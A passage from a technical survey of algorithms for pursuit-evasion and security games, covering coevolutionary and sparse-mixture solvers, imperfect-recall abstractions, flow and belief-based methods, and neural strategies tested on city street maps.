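The optimum is known only for small games, and a strategy that scores close to it there is not guaranteed to do so in a larger game. Comparing the strategy's score with the upper limit from Čermák and colleagues' program with signals could bound the error in a larger game, but that program becomes too large for memory in the same games for which people use these heuristics.

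### Evolving the evader as well

The evolutionary solver spends most of its time scoring defender strategies, because it has to check every evader route for each strategy in every generation. An evader with three options at each of 15 steps has more than 14 million routes. *Coevolution of players strategies in security games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2023) replaces the full list of routes with a second population of 200 evader plans. The two populations take turns evolving for 20 generations each. Two evader plans cross over by swapping the rest of their routes at the first node that both visit at the same time.

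The difficult part is deciding which evader plans to keep. If the solver scores them only against the best defender strategy, they all adapt to it and become nearly identical. The defender's population then finds a strategy that none of them does well against, and the evader's population adapts again, losing the plans that worked against earlier strategies. If the solver instead scores each evader plan by its highest payoff against any defender strategy, almost every plan scores well, because the population always contains some weak defender strategies. Żychowski and Mańdziuk settled on the highest payoff against the ten best defender strategies and ten random ones.

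The evader's true best response was in its population in over 84% of cases. In the rest, the defender's score may be wrong. In a zero-sum game, a missing best response can only make the score too high. In a general-sum game, it can also make the score too low, because the evader's best plan may suit the defender better than the plan that replaces it.

Because both populations have a fixed size, running time hardly grows with the size of the game. Żychowski and Mańdziuk were able to run the coevolutionary solver on search games with 50 nodes and 15 steps, and on warehouse games with 50 nodes and 20 steps. On the 60 search games with known optima, it found 17 optimal strategies, with a mean gap of 0.0102. It uses the same restricted encoding as the original solver. Żychowski, Mańdziuk and Perrault (2024) added a "hall of fame" to the coevolutionary solver, which stores strong strategies from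 earlier generations.

Neural variants handle evaders who are not fully rational by replacing the best-response calculation with a trained network. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) trains a network on past data to estimate what a defender strategy will earn, without information about the evader's preferences or typical mistakes. Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023) train a network to compare two defender strategies, which is enough for selection. In tests on games about inspecting network traffic, their method was about a hundred times faster than a mixed-integer program. These results do not show how well the networks would handle tracks. The accuracy of the scores also depends on whether future evaders behave like those in the training data.

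### Switching plans on and off

The best commitments in the Warsaw games typically mix only about six pure plans. Augmented decision space optimization (ADSO), the subject of *Scalability via Sparsity in Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), searches directly for such short mixtures instead of relying on random deletions. It gives each plan $i$ a switch $b_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a weight $w_i$. The probability of playing the plan is

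$$p_i = \frac{b_i w_i}{\sum_j b_j w_j}.$$

With weights 3, 2 and 5 and the second plan switched off, for example, the probabilities are 3/8, 0 and 5/8.

ADSO alternates between switches and weights. First it holds the weights fixed and samples many settings of the switches, turning on switch $i$ with probability $q_i$. It scores each setting against the evader's best response, then updates

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta \sum_k u_k\,(b_i^{(k)} - q_i),$$

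where $b_i^{(k)}$ is the switch in sample $k$, $u_k$ is larger for samples that rank higher, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Plans that appear in good mixtures therefore become more likely to be switched on. ADSO then fixes the best setting of the switches and adjusts the weights with CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that samples candidates from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the better ones.

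The tests covered 450 games, 150 from each of the three families. The search games had up to 40 nodes and 10 steps. The exact method of Čermák and colleagues solved 60 of the search games within 100 hours each, and ADSO matched it on 41 of these, with a mean gap of 0.0087.

| Method | Optimal search games, out of 60 | Average number of plans in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60 | 5.9 |
| ADSO | 41 | 6.9 |
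| Double-oracle sampling | 36 | 13.5 |
| Evolution | 26 | 8.0 |
| Coevolution | 17 | 8.4 |
| CMA-ES without switches | 12 | 34.1 |

The last row shows how much the switches help, since the same optimizer without them keeps dozens of nearly useless plans. But shorter mixtures can be worse. With a step size 100 times larger, ADSO reduced its mixtures in warehouse games from 6.8 plans to 3.8, and the defender's average payoff fell from 0.046 to 0.040. A mixture of seven plans is also more complicated in a search game than it sounds, because each plan contains a reaction route for every possible first discovery.

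ADSO matched the optimum in 49 of 60 warehouse games and 21 of 30 FlipIt games. It was faster than every other heuristic except coevolution. In warehouse games, its average time rose from 48 seconds on 15 nodes to about 19 minutes on 40 nodes. Because these warehouse games were zero-sum, ADSO could compute the evader's best response once per generation of weights instead of once per candidate. For zero-sum games, a linear program or the sequence-form double oracle would have been a fairer exact baseline than the slower general-sum method.

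The comparison with older heuristics also needs some caution, because their scores may have been carried over from the 2023 paper instead of coming from new runs on the same games. For every graph size and game length that both papers report, the heuristics' average scores on search games match the 2023 figures to three decimal places, although the 2023 set included larger graphs and longer games.

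ADSO uses the restricted encoding for search games and simplifies it further. To keep the number of variables small, Żychowski and colleagues assign probabilities to each edge at each time step instead of to whole routes. If these probabilities depend on nothing else, a unit's next move cannot depend on how it reached its current position. Suppose an evader hides in one of three rooms throughout, while a guard checks a room, returns to the hall and makes a second check. A guard who remembers the first room never checks it twice and finds the evader with probability 2/3. The guard always does worse if its probabilities in the hall depend only on the time step. For example, choosing each room with equal probability both times finds the evader with probability 5/9.

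## Smaller representations: forgetting, paths and beliefs

Forgetting which room it had checked lowered the guard's probability of finding the evader from 2/3 to 5/9. But a player with perfect recall can react differently to every history it can distinguish, so the number of information sets grows exponentially with the number of moves. Some of this history makes no difference to good play, and a solver that leaves it out can handle a much larger game. How much it can safely leave out depends on what the players see.

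### Forgetting old observations

An imperfect-recall abstraction merges information sets, so the player must act the same way in all the merged sets. In the three-lane game, suppose the defender blocks a lane if it finds tracks there, but forgets where it looked if it finds none. Its three "no tracks" information sets then become one.

A mixed strategy would lose nothing by this. The defender could draw a complete plan in advance, such as "look at lane 1 and, if it is clean, block lane 2", and still catch the evader with probability 2/3. But long lists of plans are what the abstraction is supposed to avoid, and a behaviour strategy makes a separate draw at each information set. If the defender looks at lane $i$ with probability $p_i$ and blocks it after a clean look with probability $q_i$, it catches an evader in that lane with probability

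$$c_i = p_i + (1 - p_i)\,q_i.$$

It can guarantee at most about 0.618. To do this, it looks at lane 1 with probability 0.618 and at lane 3 otherwise. After a clean look, it blocks lane 2 with probability 0.618 and lane 3 otherwise.

The evader still cannot hold the defender below 2/3, because a defender who knows how likely the evader is to take each lane can cover the two most likely ones. The two players' guarantees are no longer equal, so this game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Finding an optimal strategy in a game with imperfect recall is often NP-hard.

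Counterfactual regret minimization also loses its guarantee. With perfect recall, a player's total regret is at most the sum of the regrets at its information sets, so it is enough to reduce each of these separately. When a solver merges sets, their regrets can cancel. Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018), in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, give an example with two information sets whose payoffs alternate from one pass to the next:

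| | First set, action c | First set, action d | Second set, action c | Second set, action d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Even passes | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A player who can tell the sets apart plays c in the first and d in the second, and averages 5 in each. In the merged set, c and d have the same total, so the algorithm mixes them equally and averages 2.75.

### Restoring memory where it matters

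Čermák and colleagues start with a very coarse abstraction and split merged information sets when the computation shows that the player needs the missing information. They first merge all of a player's information sets that come after the same number of the player's own moves and offer the same number of actions. In the three-lane game, the defender then has one information set for the look and one for everything after it. The defender doesn't remember where it looked or what it found, so it can guarantee only 1/3.

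Their first algorithm uses fictitious play, in which the players take turns computing a best response to the opponent's average strategy and mixing it into their own average. The algorithm computes these best responses in the original game. If the evader has used lanes 1 and 2 equally often, one best response is to look at lane 1, block it if there are tracks, and otherwise block lane 2. The merged set doesn't allow this, so the algorithm splits off "tracks in lane 1" and "no tracks in lane 1" and leaves the other four sets merged.

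It also splits sets if averaging strategies in the smaller game would change the payoff of any opposing strategy. The resulting strategy is therefore exactly as exploitable in every round as the one from ordinary fictitious play on the full game.

The second algorithm uses CFR+ and keeps separate regrets for a small random sample of the original information sets. It splits a merged set when its sampled members favour different actions. This rule alone would miss the example above, because both sets favour the same action in every pass. The algorithm therefore also tracks sampled sets over longer and longer periods. If a set's average regret falls too slowly compared with the rate CFR guarantees in the full game, the algorithm removes it from the merged set.

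With high probability, the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the cube root of the number of passes. But for a game with $n$ information sets, the proof covers only runs of more than $2^n$ passes. Most of the test games had about 10,000 information sets or more, so the evidence that the method is practical comes entirely from experiments.

The tests included Graph Pursuit, where players see nearby pieces instead of tracks. The table gives the share of the original information sets that each method needed to bring the two players' combined exploitability down to 0.05:

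| Game | Information sets | CFR+ with forgetting | Fictitious play with forgetting | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Pursuit, 5 moves | About $10^4$ | 9.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Graph Pursuit, 6 moves | About $10^5$ | 2.0% | Too slow | 13.3% |
| Largest poker game | About $10^5$ | 0.9% | Too slow | 4.0% |

These methods save memory by treating some different situations as the same, whereas the double oracle does so by leaving out actions. In five-move Graph Pursuit, the double oracle reached an exploitability of 0.01 in 19 seconds with 1 GB of memory. CFR+ with forgetting took 38 seconds but needed only 38 MB. Part of the difference in memory comes from the implementation, because nobody had tried to reduce the double oracle's memory use.

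Forgetting doesn't save time in the same way, because each pass of CFR+ still goes through the whole tree. At ten million nodes per second, one pass through a tree with $10^{11}$ nodes would take almost three hours.

The results may also be less favourable in the track-leaving game, where a clean node can rule out a route for several turns. In Graph Pursuit, a sighting soon goes out of date because everyone keeps moving. The restricted Warsaw encoding also forgets information, since a unit ignores everything it sees after its first discovery. But this rule is fixed in advance, and the solver never checks whether a later discovery would have helped.

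### Routes as flows

If players learn nothing on the way, they can sometimes forget their routes at no cost. All that matters for a player's future is then its current position and the time. A solver can represent this with a time-expanded graph, which has one copy of each node for every time step and edges from each copy to the places the player can reach next. A route is a path through this graph, and a mixed strategy becomes a flow, where $f(e)$ is the probability that the player uses edge $e$:

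$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{e \text{ out of start}} f(e) &= 1\\
\sum_{e \text{ into } v} f(e) &= \sum_{e \text{ out of } v} f(e) \quad \text{for every intermediate node } v\\
f(e) &\ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Washburn and Wood used such a flow for the smuggler in their interdiction game. With time-expanded graphs, both players can move.

For example, suppose an evader crosses two city blocks and takes either the upper or the lower street in each. Its flow has four variables, and the constraints are

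$$f(\text{upper}_1) + f(\text{lower}_1) = 1, \qquad f(\text{upper}_2) + f(\text{lower}_2) = f(\text{upper}_1) + f(\text{lower}_1).$$

With 20 blocks, there are more than a million routes but only 40 variables.

Flows are sufficient if the payoff is a sum over pairs of edges, one from each player. Let $q_{ij}$ be what the evader gets when the defender uses edge $i$ and the evader uses edge $j$. With $f_d$ and $f_a$ for the two players' flows, the evader's expected payoff is

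$$\sum_{i,j} f_d(i)\, q_{ij}\, f_a(j).$$

A linear program then finds the defender's best flow. It has a variable $g(v)$ for the most that the evader can still earn from node $v$ on, and it minimizes $g$ at the start subject to

$$g(v) \ge g(w) + \sum_{i} f_d(i)\, q_{ij} \quad \text{for every evader edge } j \text{ from } v \text{ to } w,$$

with $g = 0$ at the end. In the two-block example, suppose the defender patrols either both upper streets or both lower streets, and the evader loses 1 each time they meet. The defender's best flow is to choose each side with probability 1/2. Every street then costs the evader 1/2 on average, so $g$ is −1/2 after the first block and −1 at the start.

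Researchers call games of this type normal-form games with sequential strategies. *Combining Compact Representation and Incremental Generation in Large Games with Sequential Strategies* (Bošanský, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) tested flows on the Transit Game. An evader crosses a grid while a patrol, which must return to its base by the end, tries to intercept it. Each step lowers the evader's payoff by 0.02. Each move fails with probability 0.1, which the flow constraints can include as a fixed chance event. On the smallest grid, with 18 nodes, a player who remembered its whole history would have more than two million states, compared with only about 200 combinations of node and time.

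Bošanský and colleagues also combined flows with the double oracle. Their algorithm adds single moves at particular nodes and times to the restricted game, instead of whole routes. Because routes can meet, a default move outside the restricted game may lead to a node inside it, and the flow into that node would then no longer match the flow out. The algorithm fixes this by adding the connecting moves.

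They compared the methods on the Transit Game with 12 steps and on the Border Protection Game with five steps, in which two units guard a small graph:

| Method | Transit Game | Border Protection Game |
|---|---|---|
| Full linear program with flows | 100 s | 12,177 s |
| Double oracle, whole routes | 907 s, 585 rounds | 9.5 s, 9 rounds |
| Double oracle, single moves | 53 s, 146 rounds | 13 s, 11 rounds |

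The size of the support again explains much of the difference. Equilibria of the Transit Game typically use 10–25% of each player's moves, so the double oracle needs a long list if it works with complete routes, but can combine single moves more efficiently. In the Border Protection Game, the support is only about 3%, and both versions finish quickly.

### Regret minimization on the same states

In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games*, Lisý, Davis and Bowling (2016) run CFR+ on these games with one set of regrets for each node and time, regardless of how the player got there. The player therefore has imperfect recall, but the regrets can't cancel as they did in the example with alternating payoffs.

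The reason is that a player's payoff splits into a part that depends on its earlier moves and a part that depends on its later ones. The first part is the same whatever the player does next, so it drops out when the algorithm compares actions. The second part is the same for every route to this point, because the opponent has seen nothing and can't react differently. The regrets for the different routes are therefore in fixed proportion, so reducing their sum reduces each of them. Lisý and colleagues first based their proof on the false claim that every game of this type belongs to a class of imperfect-recall games on which CFR converges. They had overlooked payoffs that come later but depend on an earlier, possibly forgotten decision. They admit the mistake in their appendix and give the argument above instead.

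On a Transit Game grid of 12 by 24 nodes, CFR+ reached an error of 0.01, half the penalty for one step, in 119 minutes, while the double oracle took almost ten hours. For an error of 0.001, the double oracle was faster than CFR+ even on the smallest grid. On a game about ticket inspection on a train line, where the double oracle did badly, CFR+ took 74 minutes to reach an error of 0.01 and the linear program took 226.

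### When one capture ends the game

In the Transit Game, the evader loses a point every time it meets the patrol, but in most security problems the first capture is final. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) uses a game equivalent to the two-block example to show why flows are no longer enough in that case.

Suppose the defender chooses the upper or lower side with equal probability. The evader can toss a coin once and stay on the same side for both blocks, or toss again at the second block. Both strategies use every street with probability 1/2, so they have the same flow and the same average of one meeting. But an evader who stays on one side meets the defender either twice or not at all, and so escapes half the time. An evader who tosses again escapes only a quarter of the time, because they have to avoid the defender in each block separately.

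An evader who gets through the first block on the upper street knows that the defender is on the lower side, so it should stay on the upper street. Even in a game without observations, the evader learns something from not having been caught. A strategy, learned or not, can't use this information if its only inputs are position and time.

Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time if payoffs are additive, but is NP-hard if only the first capture counts. In the second case, even finding a best response to a short list of opposing routes is NP-hard. They therefore go back to whole routes and use a double oracle, which finds best responses with a mixed-integer program. Every flow variable in the program must be 0 or 1, so that the flow describes a single route. For each opposing route, another variable, capped at 1, records whether a capture occurs, so a second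 meeting earns the defender nothing.

They tested this on a five-by-five grid and on a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 nodes. A linear program over all routes could not solve even modest games within six hours, while the double oracle solved much larger ones. On the Manhattan map, stopping each search for a best response after one second made the solver up to about three times faster. The restricted games the solver built were at most about five times as large as the equilibrium's support, so it added few unnecessary routes.

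Longer games were not always harder to solve. In a state park with 138 nodes, where the evader was a poacher, the running time fell when the number of routes reached around $10^{10}$. The longer game brought some very valuable locations within the poacher's reach, and the poacher then almost always went there.

On a 721-node map of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, the evader delivered supplies that lost value with each time step. The faster they lost value, the easier the game was to solve, because an evader in a hurry has fewer sensible routes. This effect was weaker in Bakhmut than on the small grid, because the players start far apart in Bakhmut and their early moves matter little.

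### Why tracks do not fit into a flow

The track-leaving game also ends at the first capture, but tracks cause a more basic problem. In a flow, the probability of reaching the next state may depend only on the player's own move and on chance. Once a unit can find tracks, the defender's state has to include what it has found, and that depends on the evader. In the three-lane game, the flow into "looked at lane 1 and found tracks" would be

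$$f_d(\text{look at lane 1}) \cdot f_a(\text{lane 1}).$$

This is a product of the two players' variables, so the constraint is no longer linear, and the set of flows available to the defender depends on the evader's strategy. The sequence form avoids the product, but only by giving the defender a separate branch for every history of discoveries.

The evader's flow is also no longer enough, because it does not distinguish between two evaders who are on the same node at the same time but took different routes. Their chances of capture can differ, since one may have left tracks where a unit is about to look and the other may not have.

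The Border Protection Game comes from the track-leaving game, and its units can find signs of a recent passage. However, these signs appear at random with probability 0.1, and in this type of game that probability can't depend on the evader's route. The signs therefore carry no information about the evader, so the short running times on this game don't show that flows can handle real tracks.

### Beliefs as states

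A third way to avoid the full tree is to keep the observations but replace their history with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the game. This works if the evader sees everything, including the units' positions and what they have found. With tracks, a state would include the positions of all pieces and the nodes with tracks. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) develops the general theory. In each turn of such a game, both players act simultaneously, chance picks the next state, and the defender receives an observation.

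Let $b(s)$ be the defender's belief that the state is $s$, and $\pi_e(a_e \mid s)$ the probability that the evader takes action $a_e$ there. After the defender takes action $a_d$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{a_e} b(s)\,\pi_e(a_e \mid s)\,T(o, s' \mid s, a_d, a_e)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a_d, \pi_e)},$$

where $T$ is the probability that chance produces $o$ and $s'$. If an evader takes the three lanes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the defender finds no tracks in lane 1, its new belief is 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

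The formula contains the evader's strategy, which the defender doesn't observe. The solver therefore computes that strategy and the value of the game together. With $\gamma$ for the weight of a payoff one turn later and $r$ for the defender's immediate payoff, the value of a belief is

$$V(b) = \min_{\pi_e} \max_{\pi_d} \Big[ \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma \sum_{a_d,\, o} \Pr(a_d, o)\, V(b') \Big].$$

In the three-lane game, the evader's choice of lane sets the defender's belief. The defender's best plan is to look at one of the two most likely lanes and, if it is clean, block the other. The value of the belief is therefore the sum of its two largest probabilities. The evader makes this as small as possible by taking each lane with probability 1/3, which gives the correct value of 2/3. Letting the evader see where the defender looks changes nothing here, because the evader can no longer switch lanes.

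Unlike in the full search game, this calculation can work backwards, because the evader knows the defender's whole history and therefore its belief.

The defender still can't play any best response to its belief, because breaking ties badly would again leave one lane too exposed. The solver therefore also records what each defender plan guarantees in every possible state. A plan that guarantees $v(s)$ in each state $s$ guarantees $\sum_s b(s)\,v(s)$ at belief $b$, which is linear in $b$. $V$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

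### Searching where the bounds disagree

Horák and Bošanský first used this structure for pursuit games in 2016. They showed that a strategy needs to depend only on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, not on the history of moves. Their algorithm recomputed the whole value function at each step, and they suggested updating it only at selected beliefs to handle larger games. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček did this the next year in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by adapting a method for single-player planning problems.

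Heuristic search value iteration keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V$. The lower bound is the maximum of the linear functions found so far. The solver gets the upper bound by interpolating between beliefs whose values it has already bounded. This works because $V$ is convex, so between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining them.

For example, suppose the evader is in lane 2 with probability $b$ and otherwise in lane 3, and the defender can block one of them. Blocking lane 2 catches the evader with probability $b$ and blocking lane 3 with probability $1 - b$, so the lower bound is the larger of the two. A defender who is certain of the lane always catches the evader, so the value is 1 at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, and interpolating between these points gives an upper bound of 1 everywhere. The bounds differ most at $b = 1/2$, where the lower bound is 1/2. Computing the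 value there lowers the upper bound to 1/2, and interpolating again makes the bounds equal at every belief.

In a longer game, the solver starts from the initial belief and simulates play in which each player uses a strategy based on the bound that is optimistic for that player. At each step, it moves to whichever possible next belief has the remaining uncertainty that contributes most to the error at the initial belief. It then goes back along the path, improving both bounds, and repeats the process until the bounds at the initial belief are close enough. Horák and colleagues prove that the method converges and demonstrate it on pursuit, patrolling and search games.

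These games have no time limit, so the method discounts later payoffs. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a capture after 14 turns is worth about half as much as an immediate one, so the resulting strategy may favor a quick chance of capture over a slower but more certain one. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this distortion but makes the search much longer. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (2021) found this approach infeasible for a pursuit game on a graph with $\gamma$ very close to 1. Its method removes the discount and solves versions of the game that stop after a fixed number of steps. A bound on the number of steps needed ensures the desired precision, and an additional upper bound often allows the solver to stop sooner. The track-leaving game has a turn limit, so it would need no discounting if the state included the turn number.

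### When neither player sees the other

A solver could apply this method to the track-leaving game by assuming that the evader sees everything. Extra information can't hurt the evader in a zero-sum game, so the resulting defender strategy would do at least as well against the real evader as against one who sees everything. But this guarantee may be weak. If the guard in the corridor game needs a turn to walk to its post, an evader who watches it arrive always takes another corridor, and the guaranteed probability of capture falls from 1/3 to 0.

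Without this assumption, the evader doesn't know what the defender has seen, so it doesn't know the defender's belief. If the evader in the three-lane game could still switch lanes, its best move would depend on how likely each of the defender's possible beliefs was, and so on the defender's strategy. A distribution over positions doesn't include those probabilities, so it no longer determines the value of the game, though it may still be a useful input for a learned strategy.

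*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, 2022) extends heuristic search to this case by replacing the belief with a probability distribution over pairs of complete histories, one for each player. Both players' strategies determine this distribution, so it can serve as the state of an equivalent game without hidden information. The search still works in principle for the track-leaving game, but the state is no longer small, because there are about as many pairs of histories after a given turn as there are nodes at that depth of the tree.

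## Learned strategies on city-sized graphs

A street map of a city district has hundreds of nodes, and the police may have five units instead of two. Exact methods can handle maps of this size if the players learn nothing during play, as in the Bakhmut supply game. Once several units react to what they see, there are far too many situations to list. Five units and one evader can be arranged on a 200-node map in about $6 \times 10^{13}$ ways.

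Since 2021, researchers have trained neural networks for such games. A network takes a description of the situation as input and computes the probabilities of the possible moves, rather than storing a separate probability for every situation. It therefore also produces probabilities for situations that never came up in training, though nothing guarantees that the probabilities are good.

### The urban network security game

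*Solving Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the game used in most of this work. An evader flees through a street network after a bank robbery or an attack and tries to reach one of several exits. The defender has several units, which these papers call pursuers. Each turn, the evader and all the units move simultaneously to neighbouring nodes. The evader wins by reaching an exit, and the defender wins if a unit reaches the evader's node or time runs out. In the track-leaving game, running out of time is a draw.

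Each side either sees the other's current position throughout the game or doesn't, which gives four versions. For example, police can see the evader if they have attached a GPS tracker to the getaway car, and cautious police may assume that the evader can see them too. The evader leaves no tracks in any version. The version in which neither side sees the other is closest to the track-leaving game, but most of the learning research lets at least one side see the other throughout.

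The game is usually easier when both sides see everything, because only the current position matters, as in cops and robbers. Two units and an evader on 200 nodes have 8 million possible positions, however long the game lasts, whereas the number of possible discovery histories in the track-leaving game grows with every turn. Unlike in cops and robbers, the players may still need to randomize, because they move at the same time.

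### From self-play to pre-trained units

The first methods adapted general algorithms for games with hidden information. NSG-NFSP (2021) is based on neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns a best response to the opponent and another imitates the average of the player's past responses. CFR-MIX (2021) replaces the tables of regrets in CFR with neural networks and was designed for teams with many joint moves. NSGZero (2022) uses neural networks to guide a tree search.

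The next two methods build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a form of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning to find best responses. Training a network from scratch for every response is slow, so Pretrained PSRO (2023) starts from a network already trained on related tasks. Grasper (2024) extends this to different starting conditions, such as new exit positions. It produces an initial strategy, which a short round of PSRO then improves.

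### Checking every path on a small grid

Zhuang and colleagues built GraphChase, an open-source platform that runs all five methods in the same environment. Their most informative test uses two small games on a 7×7 grid, each with four units and four exits. Units that play optimally always stop the evader in the easy game and stop it half the time in the hard one. The evader can't see the units, so each of its pure strategies is a path. The grid is small enough for a program to try every path against the trained units. The table gives the probability of stopping an evader that takes the path that is worst for the defender.

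| Method | Easy game, up to 6 steps | Easy game, up to 12 steps | Hard game, up to 6 steps | Hard game, up to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grasper | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

NSGZero scored only 0.06 on the easy game after 18 hours of training. On a 5×5 grid, it scored 1 on the easy game and 0.42 on the hard one. CFR-MIX was so slow that it ran only on the 5×5 grid, where it scored 0.38 on the easy game and 0.03 on the hard one.

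Zhuang and colleagues blame the way almost all these methods simplify the evader during training. The simplified evader chooses an exit, then takes a random path there that never visits a node twice. Suppose ten paths lead to an exit and the units cover nine of them. They catch this evader 90% of the time, so the exit looks well guarded, but an evader who always takes the tenth path escapes every time. The methods also train on short paths, which may leave the units unprepared for an evader who takes a detour.

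The scores on real maps look far better. On a map of Singapore with 372 nodes, four units, ten exits and 15 turns, Pretrained PSRO and Grasper both stopped the evader more than 99% of the time. On a 620-node map of Manhattan with six units, NSG-NFSP and NSGZero scored 0.87 and 0.89. But these scores only approximate the worst case, using 1,000 test games. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the Singapore game is easy, like the first grid game, or the test missed paths that would beat the units.

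Zhuang and colleagues tried four methods on a 100×100 grid with four units, 12 exits and 200 turns, but none produced a useful strategy in four days. Their paper doesn't give the optimal score for this game. If the units could reach any exit before the evader and stay there, guarding four randomly chosen exits would stop it a third of the time, so a score near zero would be a clear failure.

### Training against optimal play

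A network trained against a simplified evader learns to beat that evader. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (EPG), Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a network against optimal opponents on many graphs, then test it on graphs not used in training. Their method is for games in which both sides see everything.

Most of their games have no exits. Two units win if one of them gets next to the evader within 128 steps. A program first computes $D(p,e)$, the number of steps that the units need when they are at positions $p$ and the evader is at $e$. It sets $D = 0$ wherever the units have already won and works backwards with

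$$D(p,e) = 1 + \min_{p'} \max_{e'} D(p',e'),$$

where $p'$ and $e'$ are the positions that each side can move to. This is the same backward marking that solves cops and robbers. For two units on 500 nodes it takes about ten seconds, but for three units it can take hours.

The network then plays as the defender against an evader who follows this table. Training combines two goals, with

$$\text{loss} = \text{reinforcement-learning loss} - \beta \log \pi(a^* \mid s).$$

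The first term rewards captures. The second rewards the network for giving a high probability $\pi$ to $a^*$, the move the table gives for position $s$. The network learned more slowly with the first term alone because it rarely caught such a strong evader. When trained only to imitate the table, it did worse than with both terms.

Lu and colleagues describe each node by its shortest-path distances to the units and the evader so that the network can be used on any map. The network chooses the units' moves one at a time, taking the earlier choices into account, so it never has to list every combination of moves.

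Lu and colleagues trained the network on 152 graphs made from computer-generated dungeon maps. They tested it on ten other graphs with 100 to 231 nodes, including the board of the game Scotland Yard and street maps around landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower. Units that follow the table always win on these maps. Against the table's evader, the network won 60–100% of its games, while units that took the shortest path towards the evader won 17% or less on eight of the ten maps. On larger versions of eight maps, with 616 to 1,074 nodes, the network won 54–99% without further training, although the researchers doubled the capture distance to match the finer spacing of the nodes.

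The table is no longer optimal if the units can't force a capture. On one highly connected graph, units that followed the table won 10% of their games, while units that followed the network won 44%. The table gives a single fixed move for each position, whereas the network's moves are randomized, which makes the units harder to evade when both sides move at the same time.

For games with exits, Lu and colleagues had no exact solution to train against, so they used the rule of thumb that a unit can block an exit if it is at least as close to the exit as the evader is. The program assigns different units to the exits nearest the evader and blocks as many of these exits as it can. With five units and eight exits, the trained network scored 0.637 on a grid and 0.652 on the Scotland Yard map. Grasper, which had trained on those maps, matched the network's score on only one of them, after ten minutes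 of fine-tuning. However, the Grasper results come from its original paper, and Lu and colleagues could not fully reproduce its choice of starting positions.

### Keeping track of an evader out of sight

*R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sharply limits what the defender can see. The two units know where the evader starts, but afterwards they see it only when it is within two steps of one of them. The evader sees everything and learns the units' next move before choosing its own. Because it doesn't have to guess their move, the distance table $D$ would give optimal play for both sides if the units could also see everything. In training, the units face an evader that plays from this table.

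While the evader is out of sight, the units keep a belief about where it is. Suppose they last saw it at a junction of three streets. It may have stayed there or moved to one of the three neighbouring nodes, so each of the four gets probability 1/4. If a unit can see one of these nodes and the evader isn't there, the other three get 1/3 each. On the next turn, the probabilities spread from those nodes to their neighbours in the same way.

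This belief takes little computation, but unlike the exact belief-based methods, it assumes that the evader moves at random. When Lu and colleagues gave the program the real strategy of an evader trained to beat the units, the units' success rate on a map of the Bund in Shanghai rose from 23% to 54%.

With $b(e)$ for the probability that the evader is at $e$, the units can choose the move that minimizes

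$$\sum_e b(e) \max_{e'} D(p',e').$$

Averaging over the evader's possible positions works better than preparing for the worst one. When the evader could be almost anywhere, some position is always far away, and units that prepare for it tend to stay where they are. Averaging raised the success rate on every test map, for example from 47% to 87% around the Sydney Opera House. But the table $D$ is computed as if the units will see everything from the next step on, so the formula adds no value for a move that would only help them find the evader.

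Lu and colleagues use this rule to guide a network, which they trained on 150 artificial graphs and 150 street maps with up to 500 nodes. They tested it on the same ten maps as EPG. The table gives the share of games that the two units won on six of those maps.

| Map | EPG, full sight | R2PS, evader moves at the same time | R2PS, evader moves second | R2PS, evader trained to beat the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
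| 10×10 grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scotland Yard | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Times Square | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Sydney Opera House | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

The first two columns show units with limited sight doing better than units that see everything. Less sight can't be an advantage in itself, so other differences must explain the result. The R2PS network trained on real street maps and for more than three times as many games, and the evader could start closer to the units.

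Lu and colleagues compared their R2PS network with PSRO units trained on the test maps themselves. Against the evader who moves second, the PSRO units won 4% of their games at Times Square and none on the Scotland Yard map. On larger maps, with 744 to 2,065 nodes, the R2PS network won 33–76%. It chose each move in less than a hundredth of a second, while recomputing the distance table took between 6 and 139 seconds. The difference in speed matters if streets close during a chase. On a map around the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, the success rate rose from 20% with two units to 74% with four and 94% with six.

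### Why a learned evader can miss the worst case

All these tests depend on finding the evader who does the most damage to a given defender. That is easy if the defender's units stand still. In *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evader Pathfinding in Static Pursuit Scenarios* (2025), the evader is caught at node $v$ with probability $p_c(v)$, independently of the other nodes, so its chance of surviving a path $P$ is

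$$S(P) = \prod_{v \in P} \big(1 - p_c(v)\big).$$

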